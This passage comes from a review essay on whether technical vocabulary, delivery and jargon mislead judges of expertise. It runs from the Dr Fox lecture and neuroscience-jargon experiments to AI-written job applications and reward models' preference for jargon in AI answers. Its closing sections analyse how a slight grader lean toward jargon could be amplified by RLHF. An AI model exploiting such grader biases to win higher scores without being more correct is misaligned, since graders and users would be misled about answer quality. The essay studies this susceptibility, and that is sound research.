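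The effect was not stable either. Herbert Marsh and Ware reanalysed the data in 1982 and found that the rating form measured at least five separate things, which earlier analyses had combined into a single score. Once they separated these, delivery affected mainly the ratings of enthusiasm, while content affected the ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. The pattern also depended on motivation. In one experiment, Williams and Ware had promised half the students, before the lecture, money for correct test answers, and for those students only content mattered. Raymond Perry, Philip Abrami and Les Leventhal used a real professor lecturing on the students' own subject and found the effect in one of four groups.

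In contrast, Robert Meier and John Feldhusen reported in 1979 that a lively delivery raised scores on every part of a more detailed form, including parts unrelated to liveliness, which looks like a halo effect. A 1982 meta-analysis of twelve such studies by Abrami, Leventhal and Perry reached a conclusion between the two. Delivery had a substantial effect on ratings and much less on learning, while content had a substantial effect on learning and much less on ratings. Listeners do confuse performance with substance, but they seem to do it less when they have a reason to attend to the substance and are asked about it separately.

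### The lecture replicated

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of university students to test explanations for the favourable ratings. Because people tend to agree with statements in a questionnaire, the researchers reversed the wording of the questions and warned some groups about this habit. They dropped the introduction of Fox as a world authority to see whether prestige was responsible. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. The ratings stayed favourable throughout.

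The researchers then asked the students whether they had learned anything, a question missing from the original form. Most said they had not. Peer and Babad conclude that the students enjoyed the lecture without being fooled by it, and that this rules out educational seduction. Kurtz reports that almost all of the students denied having learned anything, but Strømsø went through the results and found that about 30% believed they had. Strømsø doubts that Fox's charm explains even this minority's belief, since students generally overestimate what they have learned.

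But a student who says she learned nothing may not have recognised the lecture as nonsense. She may have assumed that it was sound but over her head. The students who knew game theory provide better evidence, because in conversation afterwards they called the content meaningless, while still finding Fox engaging and entertaining. So knowing the field let people see that the lecture was empty, but their ratings didn't show this because the old form asked mostly about the performance. Some of the professionals in 1970 may also have had doubts they couldn't express on the form, although the responses of Peer and Babad's students can't establish what a different audience thought forty years earlier.

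### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues compared levels of training more directly. They wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 psychology findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was circular, stating that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation came with or without irrelevant neuroscience, such as a remark that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". The remark suggests where in the brain something happens but doesn't explain why people make the error. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor note in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* that expert neuroscientists had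 confirmed that such additions explained nothing.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the novices and the students but not among the experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. Taking a course in the subject apparently did not protect the students, but that result is based on only 22 people. The students also saw explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each novice or expert saw only one kind. In later research the effect has tended to be stronger when people can compare the two kinds, so the design may have made the students look more gullible than they were. The comparison between novices and experts is more reliable because both groups worked under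 the same design.

Other researchers have often reproduced the effect in people without advanced training. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found it among college students for both good and bad explanations, and brain images had no effect beyond that of the text. Bennett and McLaughlin's 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found a mild effect among laypeople. It was larger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was. A grader who judges whether an answer is right may therefore be less susceptible than the satisfaction ratings suggest.

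The evidence is weaker for technical terms from other sciences. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor reported in 2016 that people also liked explanations of biology more when they included irrelevant chemistry, and that the same was true for several other pairs of sciences. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the same materials as the 2016 study. They suggest that the effect may be changing over time.

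In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) asked 430 people at six levels of training to rate explanations of the same 18 findings from −3 to 3, in German or English. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings more among people with less training, and it lowered ratings among the best trained. The table gives the size of the effect at each level, calculated from their published coefficients. A figure of 2 means that adding neuroscience doubled the odds of a higher rating, and a figure below 1 means that it reduced those odds.

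| Highest level of training | Participants | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

By the same calculation, replacing a circular explanation with a real one also doubled the odds. For people with only a high school diploma, then, adding a pointless sentence about the brain had about the same effect as replacing a circular explanation with a real one.

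The data can't separate the effect of general education from that of training in neuroscience, although the table seems to show that any education helps and neuroscience helps most. The lower steps of the scale measure general education and the upper ones measure training in neuroscience, but in the statistical model every step changes the effect by the same amount. If only the neuroscientists had been immune and everyone else equally susceptible, the model would still have produced a slope across all six levels.

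Väth and colleagues also expected people with more training to be better at telling good explanations from bad ones, but found no sign of this. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 across all participants, and some experts gave a bare restatement two or three points. If this is right, specialists are harder to impress with irrelevant terms but no better at noticing that an explanation is missing. However, with only 84 specialists, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage, and other results suggest there is one. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. Väth and colleagues cite that study's averages as 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones, a gap three times as wide as their own. The two studies used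 different materials and participants, so the size of the specialists' advantage remains uncertain.

A classroom exercise had prompted Väth and colleagues to study the question. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates at Göttingen each rated one of the four explanations of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. Without added neuroscience, the good explanation scored 0.83 and the bad one −0.04. With it, they scored 0.28 and 0.07. The neuroscience barely raised the bad explanation's rating but lowered the good one's considerably, so the gap between them shrank from 0.87 points to 0.21. A grader who distrusts jargon could likewise mark down a correct answer because of the terms around it. However, the exercise used only one finding, and in the online experiment ratings varied between findings about as much as they did between good and bad explanations.

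### A meaningless equation

Neuroscience is at least related to psychology, but *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested the effect of adding something wholly unrelated to the research. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that colleagues there were too impressed by equations. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read two abstracts from good journals, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated each study's quality from 0 to 100. Half of them saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second. The sentence presented an equation, taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times, that "is developed to describe sequential effects", though neither abstract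 mentioned any such effects.

The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from Eriksson's means and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Readers | Advantage of the abstract with the equation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
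| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Everyone in this sample was highly educated, so general education can't have been much protection. Practice in reading research wasn't much protection either, since the equation impressed people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Familiarity with the topic also seems not to have helped. The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, and the equation still impressed readers with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, though probably few of them were anthropologists or sociologists. It didn't impress readers with technical degrees. The equation's effect differed between these two groups by 7.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.3, so the difference is unlikely to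 be chance but its size is very uncertain. Eriksson counts medicine among the fields that showed no effect, but the sample included only 16 people from medicine, which is too few to show that.

Even so, the sentence with the equation claimed that the researchers had developed a mathematical model, and readers who couldn't check the model might reasonably have given them credit for the extra work. A better control would have been a sentence announcing some equally irrelevant piece of work in plain words. Eriksson also notes that the experiment did not test why the fields differed. People who choose mathematics may be more suspicious of equations for reasons other than their training.

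In the most famous case of scholars accepting technical nonsense, the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published a 1996 article that the physicist Alan Sokal had deliberately made obscure and meaningless. Eriksson cites the hoax as proof that experienced readers don't always object when a text makes no sense. It does prove that, but one acceptance by one journal doesn't show how often editors make this mistake. There were also no comparison articles, such as the same nonsense from an unknown author or a version without the physics, so nobody can tell whether the editors were impressed by the terminology or by having a physicist write for them.

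### What kind of knowledge helps

Credentials, delivery and vocabulary came together in the Fox lecture, and only some of the later work pulls them apart. Peer and Babad removed the introduction and the ratings held up, so Fox's supposed standing was not essential to them. None of these researchers had him give the same lecture in plain words, however, and the contribution of his vocabulary is unknown. Written experiments avoid the problem of delivery. Eriksson changed only the added sentence, and Väth and colleagues kept the explanation itself word for word the same with and without neuroscience, although both made the text longer. (Several other experiments have found that length alone does not account for the appeal of neuroscience.)

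Readers may infer expertise from the quality of an explanation, even when experimenters vary credentials separately. *The Message or the Messenger* reports three mock-jury studies in which an expert witness's education and experience hardly affected how satisfying jurors found the testimony, but a more satisfying explanation of the same conclusion made the witness seem more expert. A grader who reports trusting an answer because its author is evidently a specialist may have inferred that expertise from the answer itself.

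In most of the comparisons, the people who saw through the empty material, or at least were unimpressed by it, were those who knew the field it came from: game theory for Fox's lecture, neuroscience for the remarks about brain scans, and probably mathematics for the equation. The gap-filling account would predict this, since a reader who knows what a term means can see that it supplies no missing step. Advanced degrees in other subjects gave no reliable protection. General scientific training may still help, because Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found in 2016 that people who had taken science courses or scored higher on scientific literacy were better at telling good explanations from bad. All of this evidence is correlational, and the groups of specialists were small.

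A grader may know the subject of a question thoroughly and still be unable to judge an answer that borrows its technical terms from another field. Fox's subject was the education of physicians, which his first audience knew well, and Eriksson's abstracts were about social life, but in both cases the empty part was mathematical.

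## When technical vocabulary is good evidence of expertise

A grader who can't judge an answer's content can sometimes reasonably rely on its vocabulary. Using a field's terms correctly takes some understanding, because they express distinctions that outsiders don't make. A writer who never confuses "standard deviation" (how spread out the data are) with "standard error" (how uncertain an estimate is) over several pages of argument has probably learned some statistics.

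The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that employers can learn something about a worker from a signal if able workers can produce it more easily than less able ones. Correct technical vocabulary used to fit this description well. A statistician uses the right terms without trying, while an impostor would have to study for months to do the same and would learn a fair amount of statistics in the process.

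The case for relying on vocabulary therefore depends on four claims: competent writers usually use the terms correctly, incompetent writers seldom do, a judge can recognise correct use, and competent writers are more often right. All four can be disputed, and philosophers have raised several of the objections while discussing a more general problem.

### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice has no opinions of his own on the subject, or none that he trusts enough to use. For example, a juror may hear two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell. He may not understand some of their statements because he doesn't know the words. He may understand others perfectly but have no way to check them. Translating an answer into plain language solves only the problem of unfamiliar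 words.

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a novice in believing its conclusion. In direct justification, the novice has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, he infers from how an expert argues that she has more expertise than her opponent, and therefore that her conclusion is probably correct. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, while the other never rebuts hers. The novice can't assess the rebuttals, but he can see who offers them, which Goldman considers a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise.

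Quick, smooth replies may also suggest that an expert has already thought the objections through. Goldman calls such signs "far more tenuous", since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses are just as polished. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can make money from it, as in the courts. Command of technical vocabulary seems to belong in the same category, because it is part of the performance and a coach can teach some of it.

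Arguments are only one of five kinds of evidence that Goldman thinks a novice might use. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a novice would need expertise to use any of the five well.

| Evidence open to the novice | How it might help | Levy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert may answer objections that the other can't | Good rebuttals show familiarity and rhetorical skill, which a paid advocate may also have |
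| Agreement from other experts | Independent judges are unlikely to make the same mistake | Novices can't tell how independent the judges are |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Someone qualified has already assessed the person | Both sides in lasting disputes have people with excellent credentials |
| Interests and biases | An expert with a motive to mislead deserves less trust | Each side accuses the other, and weighing the accusations takes inside knowledge |
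| Track record | Novices can check some predictions after the event | The two sides often disagree about what counted as a success |

Levy accepts that people use this evidence, but argues that it only lets them extend their existing trust to new sources. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will also trust the wrong credentials. His argument is persuasive for the disputes he has in mind, such as the one over climate change, where people have worked hard to look like experts. It is less damaging for grading, because whoever employs a grader can often collect questions with known answers and see how an answerer does on them. Goldman thought such track records might be the novice's best evidence. He pointed out that a layman who can't predict an eclipse can easily see, on the day, whether somebody else predicted it correctly.

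Competent writers sometimes avoid technical terms because they are writing for the public, and then the absence of jargon is weak evidence about their expertise. The claim that a judge can recognise correct use is more doubtful, because even invented words impressed Cruz and Lombrozo's readers. Those readers were responding to the presence of strange words, which is much easier to fake than correct use.

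*Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues against the claim that experts are more often right. It cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. If expertise means the ability to answer a field's questions correctly, then experts are more often right by definition. The objection is still a warning that in some fields the people with the training and the vocabulary may not have that ability. Goldman allows for a weak sense of "expert" that covers people who know all the evidence and all the rival opinions but have reached the wrong conclusions. Vocabulary is probably very good evidence of expertise in this weak sense, because a scholar who has defended a mistaken theory for thirty years will still use the field's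 terms correctly.

### Speaking the language of physics

Some people understand a field's vocabulary and use it correctly but can't do the field's work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, as distinct from contributory expertise, which is the ability to practise the field. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes interactional expertise as fluency in the specialists' language. People acquire it through long conversation with specialists.

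Collins developed the idea from his own experience. In 1972 he started interviewing physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences. Collins (2016) writes in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that he could discuss the subject competently over lunch, but he couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

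To test whether Collins, a sociologist, understood gravitational wave physics, a physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational wave physicist answered in writing. Nine more gravitational wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his, and tried to say which. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. *Nature* reported in 2006 that a sociologist had fooled physics judges. Collins rejects that description because he thinks the result demonstrates that he understood the field. The test was small, with one sociologist and one physicist, and it used only questions that both could answer in words. It shows that these specialists couldn't tell the two apart from seven answers, but not that Collins sounded more expert than the physicist, since two judges guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter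 of the time.

In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more people. He answered the questions, along with three gravitational wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum total was 32. The table shows the average total that each group of markers gave.

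| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by 2 physicists from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 |

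The specialists put Collins close to their colleagues and everybody else far below. The astronomers scored little higher than the social scientists, though at least one of them had attended seminars on gravitational waves for years. The social scientists unfamiliar with the work gave everyone nearly the same mark, with Collins slightly ahead. Physicists from other fields were only slightly better at telling the groups apart, and they disagreed with each other, one giving the specialists 25 and the other 19. The individual figures are rough because there were so few markers, and the only answer key was the specialists' own opinion. Still, the pattern agrees with the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience and the meaningless equation.

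One of Collins's mistakes shows that people can still know a field's terms when their knowledge is out of date. The question was which sources of noise a future detector would avoid by being underground, and Collins thought the physicists had all got it wrong. He had in mind changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air above. Physicists had accepted that answer ten years earlier, but had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

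If fluent talk is a partial form of expertise, a grader has some reason to give it credit. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) even counts speaking one's native language as an expertise, alongside gravitational wave physics. Interactional expertise includes much of the ability to answer a field's questions, which is what a written answer mainly tests, but little of the ability to do the field's tasks. Fluent talk is therefore better evidence about an explanation of how a detector works than about a calculation of how sensitive the detector will be.

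But Collins demonstrated his expertise by answering questions he hadn't chosen, for readers who knew the subject. A page of correct-looking terms is much weaker evidence. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming a correlation between gamma-ray bursts and gravitational waves. Collins asked around and found that no one else in the field had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. Collins says the paper looks to an outsider like a potential Nobel-winning contribution. In 2015 he and colleagues put it through the automated screening of a large physics preprint server, and it passed. Unlike the outsider and the software, the specialists knew whom in the field to take seriously.

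### Obscurity taken for depth

Reputation can also work in an obscure writer's favour. Sperber (2010) argues in *The Guru Effect* that readers of intellectual gurus often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". When a passage by a trusted author makes no sense, a reader can conclude either that it is bad or that its meaning is too deep for him. The more he trusts the author, the more reasonable the second conclusion looks. He may then work out a clever interpretation and credit the author with it. Among a group of admirers the effect can escalate, because each reader takes the others' admiration as further evidence of depth.

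Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts explains what is wrong with that last step. Followers' agreement is evidence for a claim only if they are more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false. Followers who would admire the master's sentence whatever it meant add no evidence, however many of them there are.

Sperber offers an argument about the psychology of trust, not an experiment. Oppenheimer's experiment is evidence against it, because students gave the harder translation of Descartes lower ratings even when it carried his name. But those students had no particular devotion to Descartes, and the effect Sperber describes may occur only when readers admire the author or can't understand the text at all. If it occurs among graders, it should be strongest when they already believe the answerer knows more than they do, as people increasingly believe about AI models.

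### How much vocabulary should move a judge

A calculation with invented figures shows how the strength of the evidence depends on who else can produce it. Suppose that half of all writers are competent, that 90% of competent writers use a field's vocabulary correctly and that 20% of incompetent writers do. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a writer who uses it correctly is competent is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%.

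If writing tools let 85% of incompetent writers use the vocabulary correctly, the same calculation gives a 0.45 / 0.875, or about 51%, chance that the writer is competent, so the judge learns almost nothing from the vocabulary.

| Illustrative figures | Without writing tools | With writing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Competent writers who use the vocabulary correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Incompetent writers who use it correctly | 20% | 85% |
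| Chance that a writer who uses it correctly is competent | 82% | 51% |
| Chance that a writer who doesn't is competent | 11% | 40% |

The deciding number is the ratio of the first two rows, which falls from 4.5 to about 1.06. Misused vocabulary is still slightly informative, since it lowers the probability from 50% to 40%. A grader could therefore reasonably mark down a writer who misuses terms even when there is no longer any reason to reward one who uses them correctly.

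The example assumes that vocabulary is the judge's only evidence, that tools don't change how competent writers write, and that half the writers are competent. If only one in ten were competent, correct vocabulary would raise the probability of competence to just 33%, even without the tools. The least realistic assumption for a lay grader is that the judge can recognise correct use. If she notices only whether technical terms are present, and 60% of incompetent writers can include them, the probability of competence falls from 82% to 60%, again without the tools.

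Competent writers can also give wrong answers. If they get 80% of a hard set of questions right and incompetent writers get 30%, a grader who knows nothing about the writers should expect 55% of the answers to be right. Correct vocabulary raises this to 71% without the tools and to 56% with them, provided that among equally competent writers it is as common in wrong answers as in right ones. Similarly, if a single AI model uses the terms correctly in nearly all its answers, right and wrong alike, the vocabulary can't help a grader tell them apart.

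### Evidence that AI has weakened the signal

A real job market has shifted toward the situation in the example. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off tasks. They measured how closely each written proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After language models became common, it no longer did, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

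Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market before AI to simulate hiring if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Neither figure describes what happened on the site.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses data from the same website, so the two studies are not fully independent. Its measure is closer to vocabulary, since it tracks how well the keywords in a cover letter match those in the job post. In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote tailored letters with one click. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written. Experienced employers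 reacted more strongly. The correlation between being contacted and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%. Employers were turning to track records, as Goldman would have advised, though this makes it harder for newcomers to get work.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports an experiment in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches both inside and outside their own area of expertise, with and without ChatGPT. According to Columbia Business School, more than 1,100 people wrote pitches and more than 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, judged them. Access to ChatGPT raised the evaluators' errors about the writers' expertise by 4 to 9%. This effect is much smaller than the collapse in the invented example, perhaps because a pitch contains much besides correct terminology.

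Cowgill and colleagues also show why the effect could go the other way. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, the boost from AI and random noise. If novices gain somewhat more from AI than experts do, the pitches become more alike and evaluators make more mistakes. Evaluators make fewer when experts gain much more, because the pitches then differ more in quality. The researchers found some support for this in their experiment. Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, AI helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became better at telling them apart. Presumably these experts had knowledge that they couldn't previously express well in English.

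The model's third possibility is that novices gain so much that their pitches overtake those of the experts, which would make an impressive pitch evidence against its writer. Something like this may have happened in scientific publishing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and scored the complexity of their writing by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. Reviewers' scores for about 7,000 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

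Long words and sentences aren't the same as technical vocabulary. Kusumegi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of detecting AI use is imperfect and can't establish causes. Weaker researchers may have relied more on AI, or reviewers may have recognised its style and disliked it. The preprints end in June 2024, and the Freelancer.com letters that Cui and colleagues studied date from 2023, when models wrote considerably worse than they do now, so the current size of the effect is unknown.

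Graders can't solve the problem by ignoring good vocabulary only when it came from a machine, because they often can't tell when it did. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, put people's average accuracy at recognising AI-generated text at 58% in studies of the kinds of writing used to judge an author's competence, where guessing would normally give 50%. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, proposes that peer reviewers should mostly disregard the writing of every paper, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The evidence doesn't support going that far. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment in which writing assistance from non-generative software raised jobseekers' hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired. Some improvements in writing evidently help readers see abilities that were already there.

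## What human graders reward in AI answers

The most direct evidence suggests that people mostly don't reward AI answers for technical vocabulary. When raters compare technical and plain versions of the same everyday answer, they usually choose the plain one. Reward models give the technical version the higher score more than twice as often as people choose it. The better-known findings about misled graders mostly concern other cues, such as confidence, length and long lists of references.

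### The same answer with and without jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of AI answers separately: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. To test jargon, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to two anonymous AI models and pick the better answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered each question, rewrote its answer in technical terms, and then rewrote the technical version in simple language. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so that any quirks introduced by rewriting would appear on both sides.

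In their example, the plain version reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

Three people judged each pair. All were recruited through Prolific and had passed its test for people who rate AI output. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice. The majority preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, which matches 19 of the 91 pairs with a clear winner. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, which is still well below half.

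The raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, which gave an average of 77.3%, while three people voting by coin toss would average 75%. The raters' overall dislike of jargon is clear, but the majority verdict on any single pair is unreliable.

The result fits the earlier experiments on explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers were less satisfied when jargon replaced plain words, unless the explanation was circular. A chatbot's answer to an everyday question usually has no obvious gap like that for a technical term to fill.

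The pairs may have differed in more than vocabulary. GPT-4o's instructions for varying length included a direction to change nothing else, but its instructions for varying jargon did not. They specified one version for "a technically proficient audience" and another for "a non-expert audience". Most people who ask a chatbot a one-sentence question are presumably not specialists, so the raters had a good reason to choose the plain version. The raters also weren't judging whether an answer was correct, and both versions were supposed to make the same claims, so the experiment can't show whether jargon makes people accept wrong answers.

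### Technical wording and missed errors

In an older experiment, graders did judge correctness. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models answer how-to questions, write product descriptions and summarise news articles. Hidden instructions set the style. One called for "complex language, long words and technical terms, as if you are an expert", and others for simple words, an assertive tone or an uncertain one. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

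| Style requested | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical and complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers in every style. Confidence clearly misled them. They marked assertive answers as wrong less than a third as often as uncertain ones, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers. Technical wording made no significant difference to how many errors crowdworkers reported. However, the percentages suggest that the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, which is too few to rule out that jargon hid a moderate number of errors.

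When a separate group gave each answer an overall mark, complex language raised the marks slightly, which seems to contradict the result of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The study design may explain the difference. Hosking and colleagues had the models write a new answer in each style, so the content could change along with the words. Their raters also saw answers from two different models side by side, without a plain version of the same answer for comparison. Complex answers also sounded more assertive, and overall marks correlated more strongly with assertiveness (0.68) than with complexity (0.53), so some of the apparent effect of technical language may come from how confident the answers sounded.

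The same researchers observed a halo effect directly. They sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these answers as containing more factual errors and more contradictions, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's statements less true or less consistent with each other.

Another early study shows that technical vocabulary can be a poor guide to which of two AI answers is better. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models to imitate ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, although the training had not improved the models' factual knowledge. When asked how "actor-critic" algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of training a system by rewards, an imitation model wrote fluently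 about actors, critics and value functions, but its answer was completely wrong. ChatGPT used the same terms in an answer that was mostly right. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the high ratings to a confident, well-structured overall style, and did not test the effect of vocabulary separately.

### How a slight lean can grow in a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs to four reward models as well as to people. On average, the reward models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The researchers call this rate skew. The reward models also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, a rate the researchers call miscalibration.

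The reward models thus showed almost no preference between the jargon and plain versions, while people disliked jargon. A judge that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with the majority on only 20.9% of pairs. One that ignored the answers and picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would have disagreed on about 49%. A developer could therefore learn almost nothing from the reward models' scores about which version people preferred on this feature. Part of the disagreement was unavoidable because the human verdicts on single pairs were noisy.

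To find out where the difference came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, graders preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. This preference is slight, and it is the opposite of what raters showed on the matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon stood out more in the matched pairs, whereas in the training data it was mixed with other features. For example, an answer with technical terms may also be more specific or more accurate, and graders may have chosen it for that reason. A reward model is trained only on the choices, not the reasons for them, so it may learn to reward the terms when graders were rewarding accuracy. The training data also combines several collections of preferences, so the 54.4% figure doesn't describe any single group of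 graders.

Some arithmetic shows how such a slight lean could grow. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If jargon alone accounted for the 54.4%, it would add ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18 points, to an answer's score. That is a small difference, but a reward model used as a judge picks the answer with the higher score, so the one with jargon would win every time if the two were otherwise equal. If other differences shift the gap in scores by a typical 0.5 points (one standard deviation), the answer with jargon would win about 64% of the time. If they shift it by a full point, it would win 57%.

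Human graders seem to favor answers formatted as lists. When only one answer in a training pair had a list-like structure, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. In the matched pairs, the reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

Training an AI model against the scores can enlarge the bonus again. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the model to raise its average score while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of a particular answer by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.18 multiplies the odds of jargon by about six. If answers with and without jargon were otherwise equally good, a model that used jargon in half its answers before training would use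 it in about 86% of them afterwards.

For jargon itself, the measured effect is less dramatic. If the bonus had acted alone, the reward models would have scored the jargon version higher in more than half of the pairs, and they did so in slightly less than half. Something else about the jargon versions, perhaps that they were harder to follow, must have lowered their scores. So the training removed most of the human dislike of jargon but didn't create a strong taste for it. (Retraining the reward models on examples in which the jargon answer loses brought their preference close to the human level.)

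Bharadwaj and colleagues also used three general-purpose AI models as judges, whose preferences differed most from those of humans on length and vagueness. All the judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently.

### Questions that graders can't answer themselves

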